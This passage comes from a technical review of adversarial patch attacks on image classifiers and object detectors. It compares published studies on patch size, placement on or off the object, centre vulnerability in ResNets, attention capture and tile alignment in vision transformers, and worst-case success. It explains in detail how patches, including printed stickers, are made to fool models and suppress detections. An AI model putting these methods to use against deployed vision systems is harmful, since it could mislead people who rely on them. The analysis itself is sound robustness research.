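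| Wang and Wang | probably 9% | one image, many positions, look like a real picture | known | untargeted over 90% |
| Brown and colleagues | about 10% | many images, positions, sizes and angles | known | targeted about 90% |
| Yang and colleagues | about 10% | one image, chosen positions | queried | targeted over 99% |
| Doan and colleagues, flowers | 10% to 20% | many images, look like a flower | known | targeted 94% to 95% |
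| *IAP* | 14% | one image, chosen position, hard to see | known | targeted 99.4% |
| Brown and colleagues, disguised | about 35% | as for the plain patch, but look like decoration | known | targeted about 90% |

These rows don't form a single curve of success against size. Success ranges from 21% to 98% at 2% coverage, and from 4% to about 73% at 5%. A line drawn from Karmon and colleagues' 74% at 2% coverage to Pintor and colleagues' 43% at 5% would even make larger patches seem less effective. The models differ as well as the demands, and the choice of model alone can matter a great deal. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports success rates from 40% to over 99% for patch attacks developed for convolutional networks and applied to several vision transformers. Two versions of one transformer differed by 26 points depending on their training data.

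## Does it matter whether the patch covers the object?

Covering the object helps a patch succeed but isn't necessary. In the most informative experiments, moving a finished patch from random positions onto the object, or onto the pixels that matter most to the model, raised success by about 1 to 9 percentage points. Patches computed for the least important parts of the image worked as well there as other patches did on the most important parts. The reason covering the object helps is less clear, because the largest study of placement did not test a harmless patch for comparison.

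### Hiding evidence and adding evidence

A patch on a dog's head hides pixels that support "dog" and adds pixels that support another class. A patch on the lawn beside the dog hides almost nothing useful to the model, so it has to succeed by adding evidence for the other class.

The averaging model used earlier for a ResNet-50 can separate the two effects. Let m_i be the local margin in cell i, meaning the amount by which the right class leads a wrong one there. The margin M of the whole image is the average of m_i over the 49 cells. Suppose a patch takes over a set K of k cells and gives the wrong class a lead of a in each of them. The new margin is

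M − (1/49) Σ_{i in K} m_i − (k/49)·a

The first subtracted term is the evidence the patch hides, and the second is the evidence it adds. The value of a is close to zero for a grey patch, and the m_i under a patch are close to zero when it sits on empty background.

Suppose, for example, that M is 6, a is 100, and the patch covers 5% of the image. The patch adds 5 units of evidence for the wrong class, so if it sits on the background, the right class stays ahead by 1. If the object fills a quarter of the frame and holds all the evidence for the right class, spread evenly, a patch on the object also hides a fifth of that evidence. This reduces the margin by another 1.2, and the wrong class wins, even though hiding evidence contributed much less than adding it. If the patch covered a head that held half the evidence, hiding would contribute 3.

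A patch can hide only the evidence in the cells it covers, but it can add far more evidence than an ordinary object would. Xiang and colleagues found that patches covering 3% of the image tended to create extremely large local logits for the wrong class. The model above also leaves out an indirect effect. Each cell responds to a wide area of the image, so a patch on the lawn can disturb the cells over the dog without covering any of the dog.

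Plain patches, such as the single-coloured rectangles of Yang and colleagues, isolate the effect of hiding the object fairly well. Their colour may still give the classifier a little evidence, since the attack worked better when the program could choose the colour than when all the rectangles were grey.

Placing a patch on the background shows what it can do without covering the object. In LaVAN, patches placed in a corner and limited to the normal range of pixel values made the target the top class in 74% of images. The toaster sticker in the 2017 demonstration also worked with the banana in full view beside it. Brown and colleagues attribute the patch's salience to training, because a network given only one correct label for each photograph has to learn to pick out the most salient item.

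Without a benign control, a fall in the right class's confidence could come from either effect. For example, if the right class has a logit of 5 and the other two classes have logits of 3 and 1, the right class's confidence is 87%. Lowering its logit by 3 reduces that to 24%, and raising the second class's logit by 3 instead reduces it to 27%.

### PatchMap

In 2025, Kimhi and colleagues carried out the largest study of placement and called the resulting dataset PatchMap. They tested a ResNet-50 with existing patches from ImageNet-Patch, which Pintor and colleagues had computed on other networks. They pasted patches 50, 25 and 10 pixels wide, without rotation, into ImageNet validation images of 224 by 224 pixels, using a grid of positions two pixels apart. They recorded the network's predicted class and confidence at every position.

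The preprint and the journal version differ on how much data this produced. In the preprint, Kimhi and colleagues describe 50,000 images and ten patches, which would require about 19 billion predictions, but they report only about 110 million. In the journal version, published in December 2025, they give the size as 2,000 images and two patches, "plate" and "electric guitar". These smaller figures fit the reported total. A patch lies wholly inside the frame at 7,744 grid positions if it is 50 pixels wide, 10,000 if it is 25 and 11,664 if it is 10. Across all three sizes, 2,000 images and two patches make about 118 million predictions.

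Kimhi and colleagues describe PatchMap as the first spatially exhaustive benchmark of patch placement. Karmon and colleagues had already moved patches across images in steps of two pixels in 2018, but used only 100 test images. PatchMap covers more images and several patch sizes, and its predictions are public.

The main results give the share of correctly classified images that the patch fooled in at least one position, and the largest fall in the right class's confidence at any position, averaged over images:

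| Patch side | Coverage | Fooled somewhere, plate | Fooled somewhere, guitar | Largest confidence drop, plate | Largest confidence drop, guitar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 4.98% | 84% | 94% | 62 points | 71 points |
| 25 pixels | 1.25% | 79% | 82% | 60 points | 62 points |
| 10 pixels | 0.20% | 69% | 71% | 45 points | 48 points |

Cutting the patch's area to a twenty-fifth lowered the share of images fooled at one or more positions by only 15 percentage points for the plate patch and 23 for the guitar patch. This measure is very forgiving because the patch needs to work at only one position, so it can make tiny patches look more powerful than they are. If each of the 11,664 positions for a 10-pixel patch had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of changing the classifier's answer, the patch would fool 69% of images at one or more positions. Neighbouring positions are far from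 independent, so this calculation only illustrates how much a search over thousands of positions can find.

A plain patch might cause errors at many of the same positions as an adversarial one. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) describes a defence that slides a plain square over an image and checks whether the prediction changes. On pictures of handwritten digits with no adversarial patch, the model usually still classified the digit correctly with the square at almost every position, but covering a few places caused errors. A few images had large clusters of such places. Counting an image as fooled if any position causes an error would therefore make a plain square look like an effective attack.

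The smaller patches are also shrunken copies of the 50-pixel ones, so a patch computed at 10 pixels might work better. The more of the pattern is lost in shrinking, the more likely it is that the errors come from the patch covering pixels. Kimhi and colleagues don't report results for a grey, white or random patch at any size.

Choosing the best patches raises the results somewhat. In the journal version, Kimhi and colleagues explain that they tested all ten patches at 50 pixels on 50 random images and kept the two that did best. Those two fooled the model at some position in 84% and 94% of images, compared with 76% to 83% for the other eight. The main results give the same 84% and 94%. Rates from 50 images have margins of error of about 7 to 10 points, so two separate tests would be unlikely to match exactly for both patches, and one table may repeat the other's figures.

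### Aiming at the object

Kimhi and colleagues then tested a simple way to aim a patch at the object. They used DeepLab-v3+, a segmentation model, which estimates for each pixel what kind of thing it belongs to. If g_b is the probability that a pixel is background, the pixel's object score is

S = 1 − g_b

The program slides an empty square the size of the patch over the image and chooses the position where the total of S inside the square is largest. It needs no access to the classifier. The rationale is that covering the pixels that identify the object should reduce the classifier's accuracy without further optimisation.

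They compared this rule with a random position and with a fixed rule, which used the best of four preset offsets from the centre of the image. The preprint gives these untargeted success rates for the 50-pixel plate patch:

| Model | Random | Fixed | Aimed at the object | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 32% | 46% | 7 points |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 36% | 31% | 39% | 3 points |
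| ResNet-18 | 57% | 46% | 63% | 6 points |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48% | 41% | 55% | 7 points |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 37% | 35% | 43% | 6 points |

These gains are smaller than those in the abstract, where Kimhi and colleagues report 8 to 13 points over random or fixed placement across five architectures. They explain in the text that 8 is the average gain over random placement and 13 is the average over fixed. For the four normally trained networks in the rows above, those averages are 6.5 and 13. The other two patches tested at 50 pixels, "electric guitar" and "typewriter keyboard", gained 4 to 6 points over random placement. At 25 pixels, most gains were 2 or 3 points.

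The 13 points are weak evidence on whether covering the object matters, because the fixed rule did worse than random placement. Most subjects are near the middle, so offsets from the centre should hit the object more often than random positions do. Kimhi and colleagues don't give the size of the offsets, which may have been large enough to move the patch off the object.

Kimhi and colleagues report one larger gain over random placement in their text. A 10-pixel patch, the one whose coverage they misstate as 2%, reportedly fooled a ResNet-18 on 27% of images when aimed at the object, compared with 18% at random positions and 14% at fixed ones. They list the sizes in this test as 5, 15, 25 and 50 pixels, so it is unclear where the 10-pixel figures come from.

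The journal version changes few of these results. Kimhi and colleagues slightly revised the figures for EfficientNet-B1 and added CLIP, for which the 50-pixel plate patch succeeded 44% of the time at random positions, 43% at fixed positions and 47% at aimed positions. They also added average gains over random placement, which they give as 2.4 to 5.8 points depending on the patch and its size, but the rows give averages of 2.4 to 5.0. The abstract still gives the gain as 8 to 13 points, the 2% error remains, and the study still has no benign control.

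A new table in the journal version also conflicts with an older one. With the 50-pixel plate patch on a ResNet-50, the new table shows confidence falling by an average of 63 points at random positions and 69 at aimed ones. But in the main results, the largest fall at any position averaged only 62 points. No position can lower confidence more than the worst position on the same image, so the two tables must use different images or different definitions.

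In the journal's published reviews, one reviewer called the comparison with random and fixed placement weak and asked for tests against placement by Grad-CAM heatmaps. Kimhi and colleagues replied that Grad-CAM needs the classifier's weights and their rule doesn't. None of the three reviewers asked for a benign control.

### What the gain from aiming measures

Comparing aimed and random positions probably understates the difference between placing a patch on the object and placing it on the background, because a randomly placed patch often touches the object anyway. If the object is a centred square that fills a quarter of a 224-pixel image, a randomly placed 50-pixel patch touches it 85% of the time and lies wholly on it 13% of the time. A 10-pixel patch touches it only 32% of the time, so the contrast between aimed and random positions is sharper for small patches.

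The segmentation model can also miss the object. Its training data has 20 kinds of object, such as dogs, cars and chairs, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. In a photograph of a volcano, for example, the model may give the highest object score to something irrelevant.

Even on a recognised object, the patch's position matters. Kimhi and colleagues compared maps of the object score with maps of the confidence drop on a ResNet-18. Most of the positions where confidence fell most were on the object, but much of the object was not especially vulnerable. A patch does more damage on a distinctive part, and they give a dog's head as an example. The formula above predicts this if the head holds more of the evidence than the flank.

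Above an object score of 0.2, the score correlated strongly with the drop in confidence, especially for small patches. Below 0.2, the correlation was weaker. Kimhi and colleagues suggest that a patch below this score acts as a new object in the scene, and that a patch covering part of the object sometimes has no more effect than one beside it. They think patches work partly by adding evidence, although they designed their rule around hiding the object.

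Results from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 suggest, though only indirectly, that much of the gain from aiming the patch at the object comes from hiding the object. In the earlier transfer tests, models trained this way responded little to the ImageNet-Patch patterns. If the same is true of this network, and the gain came mainly from the patterns, aiming should have helped it much less than the ordinary network. But averaged over the three patches at 50 pixels, aiming gained 4.7 points on the adversarially trained network and 5.0 on the ordinary one.

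On the ordinary ResNet-50, aiming the plate patch at the object raised its success from 39% to 46%. Testing a grey patch of the same size could show whether this gain came from hiding the object. If aiming raised the grey patch's success by as much, say from 5% to 12%, hiding could explain the whole gain. If the grey patch stayed at 5%, the plate patch's pattern would have to work better on the object.

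### Placement by saliency

In 2020, Fendley and colleagues tested placement differently and concluded that it hardly mattered. They used gradients to find the most and least salient places in each image, meaning those with the most and least influence on the score for the image's correct class. They reasoned that a patch at the most salient place should hide the best cues for the correct class and replace them with cues for the target. They computed patches for the most salient, least salient or random positions, then tested every patch at all three kinds of position.

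They used the same ResNet-50 and 100 target classes as in their size experiments, and reported targeted success separately for the 15 easiest, 15 middle and 15 hardest targets. The table shows the middle and hardest groups:

| Targets | Positions in training | Tested at most salient | Tested at random | Tested at least salient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 15 | most salient | 88.8% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
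| Middle 15 | random | 89.7% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| Middle 15 | least salient | 72.9% | 65.3% | 88.5% |
| Hardest 15 | most salient | 47.5% | 34.3% | 23.8% |
| Hardest 15 | random | 42.7% | 34.9% | 23.8% |
| Hardest 15 | least salient | 25.6% | 18.8% | 49.7% |

Fendley and colleagues write that salient positions gave a slight gain that was not statistically significant, but the gain in the middle group was probably not due to chance. In that group, patches trained at random positions did 5.6 points better at the most salient positions than at random ones, with a standard error of about 1.5 points if the 15 target classes are treated as independent samples. In the hardest group the gain was 7.8 points, but success varied so much between classes that the standard error is about 5.5. The easiest targets gained only 1.2 points, from 94.8% to 96.0%, because they had little room to improve.

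The gap between the most and least salient positions was larger still, at 13 points for the middle group and 19 for the hardest. Comparing these positions is closer to comparing the object with the background, although saliency is an imperfect guide to where the object is. Fendley and colleagues don't state the patch's size for this test, and a large patch centred on the least salient position may still overlap the object.

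They also concluded that a patch generally works best when its test positions match its training positions. This is clearly true for the least salient positions, where patches trained for them beat randomly trained ones by 12 points in the middle group and 26 in the hardest. At the most salient positions, specialised training made little difference, with results about one point worse in the middle group and about five points better in the hardest.

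The best evidence that a patch needn't cover important pixels comes from patches trained and tested at the same kind of position. In the middle group, these patches succeeded 88.5% of the time at the least salient positions and 88.8% at the most salient. In the hardest group, the figures were 49.7% and 47.5%. An attacker who knows that the patch will lie on an unimportant part of the scene can train it for such positions, apparently without reducing its success rate.

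It is less obvious why training for unimportant positions works so well. Those positions may cluster near the edges and corners of the image, while salient positions depend on where the object is. If so, a patch trained for unimportant positions has to work in fewer places, which could make up for hiding less of the object.

### Does the scoring explain the disagreement?

Kimhi and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, while Fendley and colleagues counted only the target class. Hiding the object should help more under the first measure. In the earlier Labrador example, the logits were 12 for "Labrador", 10 for "golden retriever" and 0 for "toaster". If a patch hides enough of the dog to lower the "Labrador" logit by 3 and changes no other logit, the model answers "golden retriever", which is an untargeted success without any added evidence for another class. A targeted attack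 would still have to raise the "toaster" logit by more than 10, compared with more than 12 if the patch hid nothing.

The two teams measured similar effects despite scoring success differently, so their disagreement over whether there is an effect is mainly about how to describe a gain of about five points. In tests by Fendley and colleagues, moving the patch from random positions to the most salient ones raised targeted success by 1 to 8 points. In the main tables of Kimhi and colleagues, aiming the patch at the object raised untargeted success by 2 to 7 points.

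The scoring could still matter, since the experiments differed in other ways that could have cancelled its effect. Fendley and colleagues attacked the model they had used to compute the patches, while Kimhi and colleagues mostly attacked models that Pintor and colleagues had not used. The two teams also chose positions differently. Scoring the same patches both ways would be a better test. PatchMap already contains the data for it, because its files record the predicted class at every position, but Kimhi and colleagues report only the untargeted rates.

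Kazoom and colleagues found that moving 32-pixel patches from random positions to the peak of a Grad-CAM heatmap raised both measures on a ResNet-50, untargeted success from 5.0% to 97.8% and targeted success from 2.2% to 93.8%. These differences are far larger than those in the other two studies, but they are weak evidence about whether covering the object matters. The heatmap marks the regions that support the target class, and the object may be elsewhere. Targeted success was zero at the centre of the image, where the object usually is.

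Their results are also inconsistent. For a vision transformer with the same clean accuracy, one table lists a targeted success rate of 57.9% at random positions with 64-pixel patches, while another lists 97.9% at random positions with what appears to be the same full method. A discrepancy this large makes it impossible to tell how much placement contributed.

### Detectors can miss objects that the patch doesn't touch

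Object detectors are a useful comparison because they report each object separately. Brown and colleagues expected a toaster patch to make a detector report a toaster without affecting its other detections. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) instead trained a universal patch to increase the errors of the detector YOLOv3 over the whole image, and it suppressed detections of objects far from the patch.

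The patch was 80 to 120 pixels wide in a 416-pixel image, so it covered 3.7% to 8.3% of the image, and it appeared at random positions. Lee and Kolter measured mean average precision, a score that depends on both how many objects a detector finds and how many false detections it makes. At the confidence threshold used for real-time detection, the score fell from 40.9% to 7.2%. Some of the patches must have covered objects, but that can't explain most of the fall, because a patch made by an older method, with its colours also kept in the valid range, lowered the score only to 26.8%. In a webcam demonstration, a printed patch suppressed the detection of objects it didn't overlap, although it had less effect on distant ones.

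The white-patch control that Pavlitskaya and colleagues used removes the effect of covering. For each image, they calculated

success = max(0, 1 − N_adversarial / N_white)

where the two numbers are the objects that YOLOv3 found with each patch, and averaged the result over all images. An object hidden by both patches therefore doesn't count as suppressed. With patches covering 5.8% of the image, trained and tested at random positions, success reached 73.5%. Using a colour other than white for the control made no significant difference.

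## Which parts of the frame are most vulnerable, and does the model's architecture matter?

On ResNets, small patches work best near the centre of the frame, even when the object is in a corner. On standard vision transformers, they work about equally well anywhere, though better when they line up with the grid of tokens. These differences matter when the attacker cannot choose the patch's position. An attacker who can search for the best position fools ordinary models of both kinds on almost every image, using a patch that covers 0.5% of the image.

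Most of this evidence comes from image-specific, untargeted, white-box patches. Position probably matters less for large universal patches such as those of Doan and colleagues, which worked almost equally well at nine different positions.

### Centre and corner

Gu and colleagues computed 16-pixel patches for each of the 196 token positions in a 224-pixel image and mapped how often they succeeded at each position. Success clustered around the centre on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 but was similar everywhere on DeiT-tiny and DeiT-small. Each overall success rate averages 19,600 images, so the rate for a single position is probably based on about 100 images (19,600 / 196). That gives a margin of error of up to 10 points per position, so the maps can show a broad cluster but can't rank neighbouring positions.

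In *Give Me Your Attention* (2022), Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues found the same contrast with a different attack. They fitted a 16-pixel patch to each of 1,000 images, once in the top left corner and once at the centre. The last two columns below show untargeted success, calculated from their robust accuracies. The models marked 384 take images 384 pixels wide, so the patch covers 0.17% of the image instead of 0.51%.

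| Model | Robust accuracy, corner | Robust accuracy, centre | Success, corner | Success, centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.0% | 31.1% | 39% | 61% |
| ViT-B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| ViT-B, 384 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 98% | 97% |
| DeiT-B | 13.1% | 11.7% | 84% | 86% |
| DeiT-B, 384 | 40.6% | 45.9% | 50% | 44% |

Moving the patch from the corner to the centre raised its success rate on the ResNet-50 by 22 points. The rate could not rise that much on the two ViT-B models, because the corner patch already fooled them almost every time. It could have on the two DeiT-B models, but it rose by only two points on one and fell by about six on the other.

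Choosing the position by the image's content also strengthens the attack more on ResNets than on DeiT models. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared patches on random tokens with patches on tokens chosen for each image. Compared with random placement, choosing the most salient token lowered the robust accuracy of ResNets by 8 to 9 points, while choosing the token that drew the most attention lowered that of DeiT models by 1 to 3 points. With random positions, robust accuracy was 25% on DeiT-B and 20% on ResNet-18, yet choosing the token lowered it by 2.6 points on DeiT-B and 7.8 on ResNet-18. Having less accuracy left to lose therefore doesn't fully explain the smaller drop on DeiT.

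### The photographs or the network?

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a patch at the centre is more likely to cover the object. To test whether this explains why central patches succeed more often against a ResNet-18, Gu and colleagues attacked the model on images with the main object in a corner. Success was still clearly higher at the centre of the frame than in the corners. They then attacked DeiT-tiny on images with the object exactly in the middle, and success was still about the same at every position. They concluded that the ResNet's vulnerability at the centre comes from its architecture.

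This test rules out the object's position in the test images as the cause of the cluster, but the training images could still be responsible. A ResNet trained on photographs of centred objects might have learned to rely more on the middle of the frame. The DeiT models are evidence against this, since Gu and colleagues trained them on the same photographs with the same settings and found no such cluster.

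They suggest this is because pixels at the centre can affect more units of a convolutional network than pixels in the corners. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) describes how this happens. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels computes each output from a pixel and its eight neighbours, so a pixel well inside the image contributes to nine outputs. With the usual border of zeros around the image, a corner pixel contributes to only four. The difference grows with depth. A corner pixel has 44% as many paths through one such layer as an interior pixel, 31% as many through two such layers and 23% as many through three.

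Alsallakh and colleagues counted these paths for every input pixel of VGG-19. With a 512-pixel image, the loss of paths was moderate and limited to the periphery, but the affected area takes up a larger share of a smaller image. In the last layers of a ResNet, where one cell spans 32 pixels of a 224-pixel image, a single filter is enough to put the outermost of the seven rows at a disadvantage. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) likewise reports that activations near the border pass less information forward because they have fewer connections to later layers.

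The number of paths is only a rough guide to influence, because the network can give some paths much larger weights than others. It plausibly explains why patches near the edge are weak, but it isn't clear that it explains the whole cluster at the centre. A direct test would be to map the vulnerable positions in a ResNet trained with mirrored pixels at the border instead of zeros, because mirroring that includes the border pixels gives every pixel the same number of paths.

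Such a change did help an object detector. Alsallakh and colleagues studied a traffic-light detector that gave a clearly visible light a score of only 7% when the light lay in one horizontal band of the frame. Moving the image up or down made the light detectable again, and so did switching to mirrored borders. They also found that ResNets with 224-pixel inputs apply some of their padding only at the top and left. The four corners may therefore not be equally vulnerable, and Lovisotto and colleagues' results for the top left corner may not hold for the bottom right corner used in LaVAN.

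### Why position matters less to a transformer

In DeiT, every token can draw directly on every other token, however far apart they are. In simplified form, layer l computes the new vector of token i as a weighted average of the vectors from the layer before:

x_i^l = Σ_j α_ij · x_j^(l−1), where α_ij = exp(Z_ij) / Σ_k exp(Z_ik)

The score Z_ij measures how well token i's "query" vector matches token j's "key" vector, both of which the network computes from the tokens. The formula doesn't include the distance between the tokens. Position affects the score only through a vector that the network adds to each token at the start.

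Suppose an image has 196 tokens plus the extra one that DeiT uses to classify the image. If all attention scores are equal, each token gets 0.5% of the weight. If the patch's score is 5 higher than the rest, the patch gets 43%, and if it is 8 higher, 94%. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the queries in trained transformers tend to lie close together and away from the keys. A patch that moves its own key towards the queries can therefore attract attention from nearly all tokens, wherever it is in the frame.

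Gu and colleagues measured this attraction through the gradient of the correct class's score. On DeiT-small, a 16-pixel patch accounted for 1.98% of the total gradient, almost four times its share of the area. On ResNet-50 it accounted for 0.42%, slightly less than its share of the area. They also divided all the attention scores by a constant before applying the softmax, which evens out the weights. In the example above, dividing by 2 cuts the patch's share of attention from 94% to 22%. Evening out the weights made DeiT harder to fool with little loss of accuracy on clean images, which supports the view that attention causes the vulnerability.

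Cutting the image into tokens isn't enough to make a model this vulnerable. Gu and colleagues also attacked a Mixer model, which uses the same kind of tokens but no attention, and fooled it 31.4% of the time, about as often as the ResNet-50. Swin Transformers were about as hard to fool as convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues suggest this is because Swin limits attention to small windows and shifts them between layers.

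### Aligning a patch with the tokens

Each of DeiT's 16-by-16-pixel tiles holds 768 numbers, because each pixel has three colour values. The network multiplies these numbers by a fixed matrix to get the token's first vector, then adds a vector for the tile's position. An attacker whose 16-by-16-pixel patch exactly covers one tile controls all 768 numbers. If the patch is centred where four tiles meet, the attacker controls a quarter of the numbers in each.

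A patch placed at random matches a tile exactly in one of 256 cases. On average, it covers 56% of the tile it overlaps most. A patch that controls only part of a token is much weaker than one that controls all of it. When Lovisotto and colleagues shrank their corner patch to 8 pixels wide, so that it covered a quarter of one tile, DeiT-B's robust accuracy rose from 13.1% to 65.3%.

Gu and colleagues tested the effect of misalignment by computing patches for random positions instead of exact tiles. The attack's success rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. The attacker still knew where each patch would be and fitted it to that position, so the 13.6-point drop reflects losing full control over a token. DeiT-small remained easier to fool than the ResNet-50.

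Moving a finished patch is a harsher test. Gu and colleagues fitted patches to exact tiles and then shifted them without any further optimisation:

| Shift | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 61.5% | 63.3% |
| 1 pixel in one direction | 0.06% | 0.27% | 2.54% |
| 16 pixels in one direction | 0.31% | 8.43% | 29.15% |
| 32 pixels in one direction | 0.48% | 4.26% | 18.19% |
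| 16 pixels in both directions | 0.35% | 4.97% | 21.23% |

A one-pixel shift ruins the patch on every model, as it did for LaVAN's image-specific patches. On DeiT, the shift makes the network multiply each of the patch's pixels by a weight meant for its neighbour, so the token's vector changes completely. After a shift of 16 pixels, the patch fills another tile exactly and produces the same vector as before, apart from the part that encodes position. Gu and colleagues call these patches "highly effective", which fits DeiT-tiny better than DeiT-small, because they kept nearly half their success on the first but only about a seventh on the second.

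The same pattern holds for patches 112 pixels wide, which cover a quarter of the image. On DeiT-small, they succeeded 34.5% of the time after a shift of 16 pixels in one direction, but only 5.25% of the time after a shift of 4. On the ResNet-50, they succeeded about 6% of the time after either shift.

### Patches that work off the grid

An attacker can't line up a printed sticker with a grid of 16-pixel tiles, so these results might suggest that transformers are safe from stickers. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, showed that they aren't. He trained a small image-generating network to produce a universal patch for a chosen class, pasting the patch at a new random position at each step. Almost none of these positions matched the grid. The attack was white-box, and targeted success was as follows:

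| Patch side (pixels) | Coverage | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4.6% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64 | 8.2% | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80 | 12.8% | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

A larger patch covers some whole tiles wherever it is placed. With 16-pixel tiles, a 48-pixel patch covers at least four and an 80-pixel patch at least 16. The pattern still has to work at every offset from the grid, which may be one reason the 48-pixel patches did so poorly on the two ViT models. Success on those models rose steeply between 5% and 13% coverage, close to the 10% that the toaster patch needed on convolutional networks in 2017. Shao also printed the patch and fooled ViT-B/16 in photographs taken indoors and outdoors, but gives examples instead of a success rate.

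Swin was the easiest of Shao's models to fool, but Gu and colleagues found it harder to fool than other transformers. The two attacks differ in almost every respect. A small patch fitted to one image, like Gu's, may depend on capturing attention across the whole frame, which Swin's windows prevent. A large universal patch, like Shao's, can also work by supplying strong evidence for the target class. Whatever the reason, a model's resistance to one kind of patch doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another.

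Results from 2025 have not settled how much a patch's position in the frame affects attacks on transformers. Kazoom and colleagues report that a 32-pixel patch fooled ViT-B/16 on 96.7% of images when placed at the centre and 2.7% when placed at random. This seems to contradict Gu and colleagues' maps, which show similar success across the frame, but Kazoom and colleagues' comparison mixes the effect of central placement with that of alignment to the model's 16-pixel tiles. In a 224-pixel image, a centred 32-pixel patch starts at pixel 96, six tiles from the edge, so it covers exactly four tiles, which a randomly placed patch rarely does.

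Their other rows are hard to reconcile with either effect. A 64-pixel patch is also aligned at the centre, yet it fooled ViT-B/16 more often at random positions (87.9%) than at the centre (79.9%). ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16 have the same two success figures (22.26% and 7.56%) for 32-pixel patches at random positions, which suggests a copying error.

Other work from that year leaves the question open. In PatchMap, Kimhi and colleagues mapped only a ResNet-50 but plan to add a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, in a later release. *Vision Transformers* tested four transformers but left the effect of placement to future work.

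### Do the differences survive stronger attacks?

In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) challenged the earlier comparisons with a stronger attack that also searches for the best position. For each image, they briefly optimised a 16-pixel patch at 196 positions aligned with the grid and 169 centred on the points where four tiles meet. They then optimised the most promising fifth of each type for another 480 steps. The table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 images. XCiT-S is a transformer with a different form of attention and added convolutional layers.

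| Model | Training | Aligned | Unaligned | Attacker may use either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | under 2% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| XCiT-S | ordinary | 6.7% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| DeiT-S | adversarial | 24.7% | 22.5% | 21.4% |
| XCiT-S | adversarial | 20.4% | 20.1% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 15.3% | 17.4% | 14.5% |

For comparison, the strongest single-patch attacks in Fu and colleagues' selection tests left a robust accuracy of 6.25% on DeiT-S and 24.0% on ResNet-50. Part of the improvement must come from trying so many positions, but better optimisation matters too. Croce and Hein also reduced DeiT-B's robust accuracy to zero with the patch fixed in the top left corner, where Lovisotto and colleagues had reduced it to 13.1%.

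The attacker no longer needs to align the patch. On the ordinary DeiT-S, aligned patches still pushed the model much further towards a wrong answer, but unaligned ones were enough to fool it on every image. On XCiT-S, unaligned patches did slightly better. Alignment therefore matters mainly to an attacker who has a weaker method, can't choose the position, or has to move a finished patch.

Transformers are also not consistently easier to fool than convolutional networks once the attacker can search. The gap between DeiT-S and the ResNet-50 shrinks to 12 images in 1,000, and XCiT-S is harder to fool than either. With adversarial training, DeiT-S does better than the ResNet-50, but a ConvNeXt that Croce and Hein trained themselves reaches 21.9%, about the same as DeiT-S. The ranking depends on design details and training as much as on whether a model uses attention.

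Differences in training can change the result of a comparison between architectures. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) describes an attack with textured patches in which DeiT-S at first looked much more robust than a ResNet-50. The suspected cause was that DeiT-S, unlike the ResNet-50, had trained on heavily altered images, including pictures with a piece of another picture pasted in. According to Croce and Hein, the two models were about equally robust after similar training. Gu and colleagues had matched the training of their own models for this reason, so the gap they found at fixed patch positions is harder to dismiss as an effect of training.

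The ResNets' weakness at the centre has held up better, although Croce and Hein didn't test it directly. Their search lets the attacker pick a vulnerable position in each image, so it can succeed on almost every image even if most positions are safe. When Lovisotto and colleagues strengthened their own attack on the ResNet-50, the difference in robust accuracy between corner and centre grew from 13.6 to 17.9 points. An even stronger attack could still remove this difference by succeeding at both positions.

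Adversarial training changes which positions are vulnerable. Croce and Hein mapped how far a patch at each position could push a model towards a wrong answer. On all three adversarially trained models, the most damaging positions lay on the features that identify the object. The ordinary models showed no such pattern. An attacker targeting an adversarially trained model therefore gains more from knowing where the object's distinctive parts are than from knowing where the centre of the frame is.

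## How far apart are average and worst-case positions, and what can defences guarantee at each size?

A patch can succeed many times more often at the best position in each image than at a random one. In one test on handwritten digits, an attack worked in at least one position on 45% of images, but in only about 3.5% of all combinations of image and position. Certified defences limit an attacker's success even at the best position. On ImageNet, the best-established ones guarantee a correct answer on 62% to 65% of images, whatever the position and content of a square patch covering 2% of the image.

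### Three success rates for one patch

Suppose an attacker tries one patch at five positions in each of four images, with these results:

| | Position A | Position B | Position C | Position D | Position E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | fooled | – | – | – | – |
| Image 2 | – | fooled | – | – | – |
| Image 3 | – | fooled | fooled | – | – |
| Image 4 | – | – | – | – | – |

The patch works in 4 of the 20 combinations, so its success rate at random positions is 20%. An attacker who must use the same position in every image would choose B and succeed on 50% of images. An attacker who can choose the position separately for each image would succeed on 75%.

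The three rates always come in this order. Let a(x, l) equal one if the patch fools the model at position l in image x, and zero if it doesn't. Then

E_x E_l[ a(x, l) ] ≤ max_l E_x[ a(x, l) ] ≤ E_x[ max_l a(x, l) ]

The average on the left understates what an attacker with any control over the position can do. The maximum on the right assumes that the attacker sees the finished image, can test positions on the model and can place the patch to the exact pixel. Someone editing an image file may be able to do all that, but someone who puts a sticker on a wall can't move it to the best position for each photograph. The maximum also rises as a study tests more positions, so maximums from coarse and fine grids are hard to compare.

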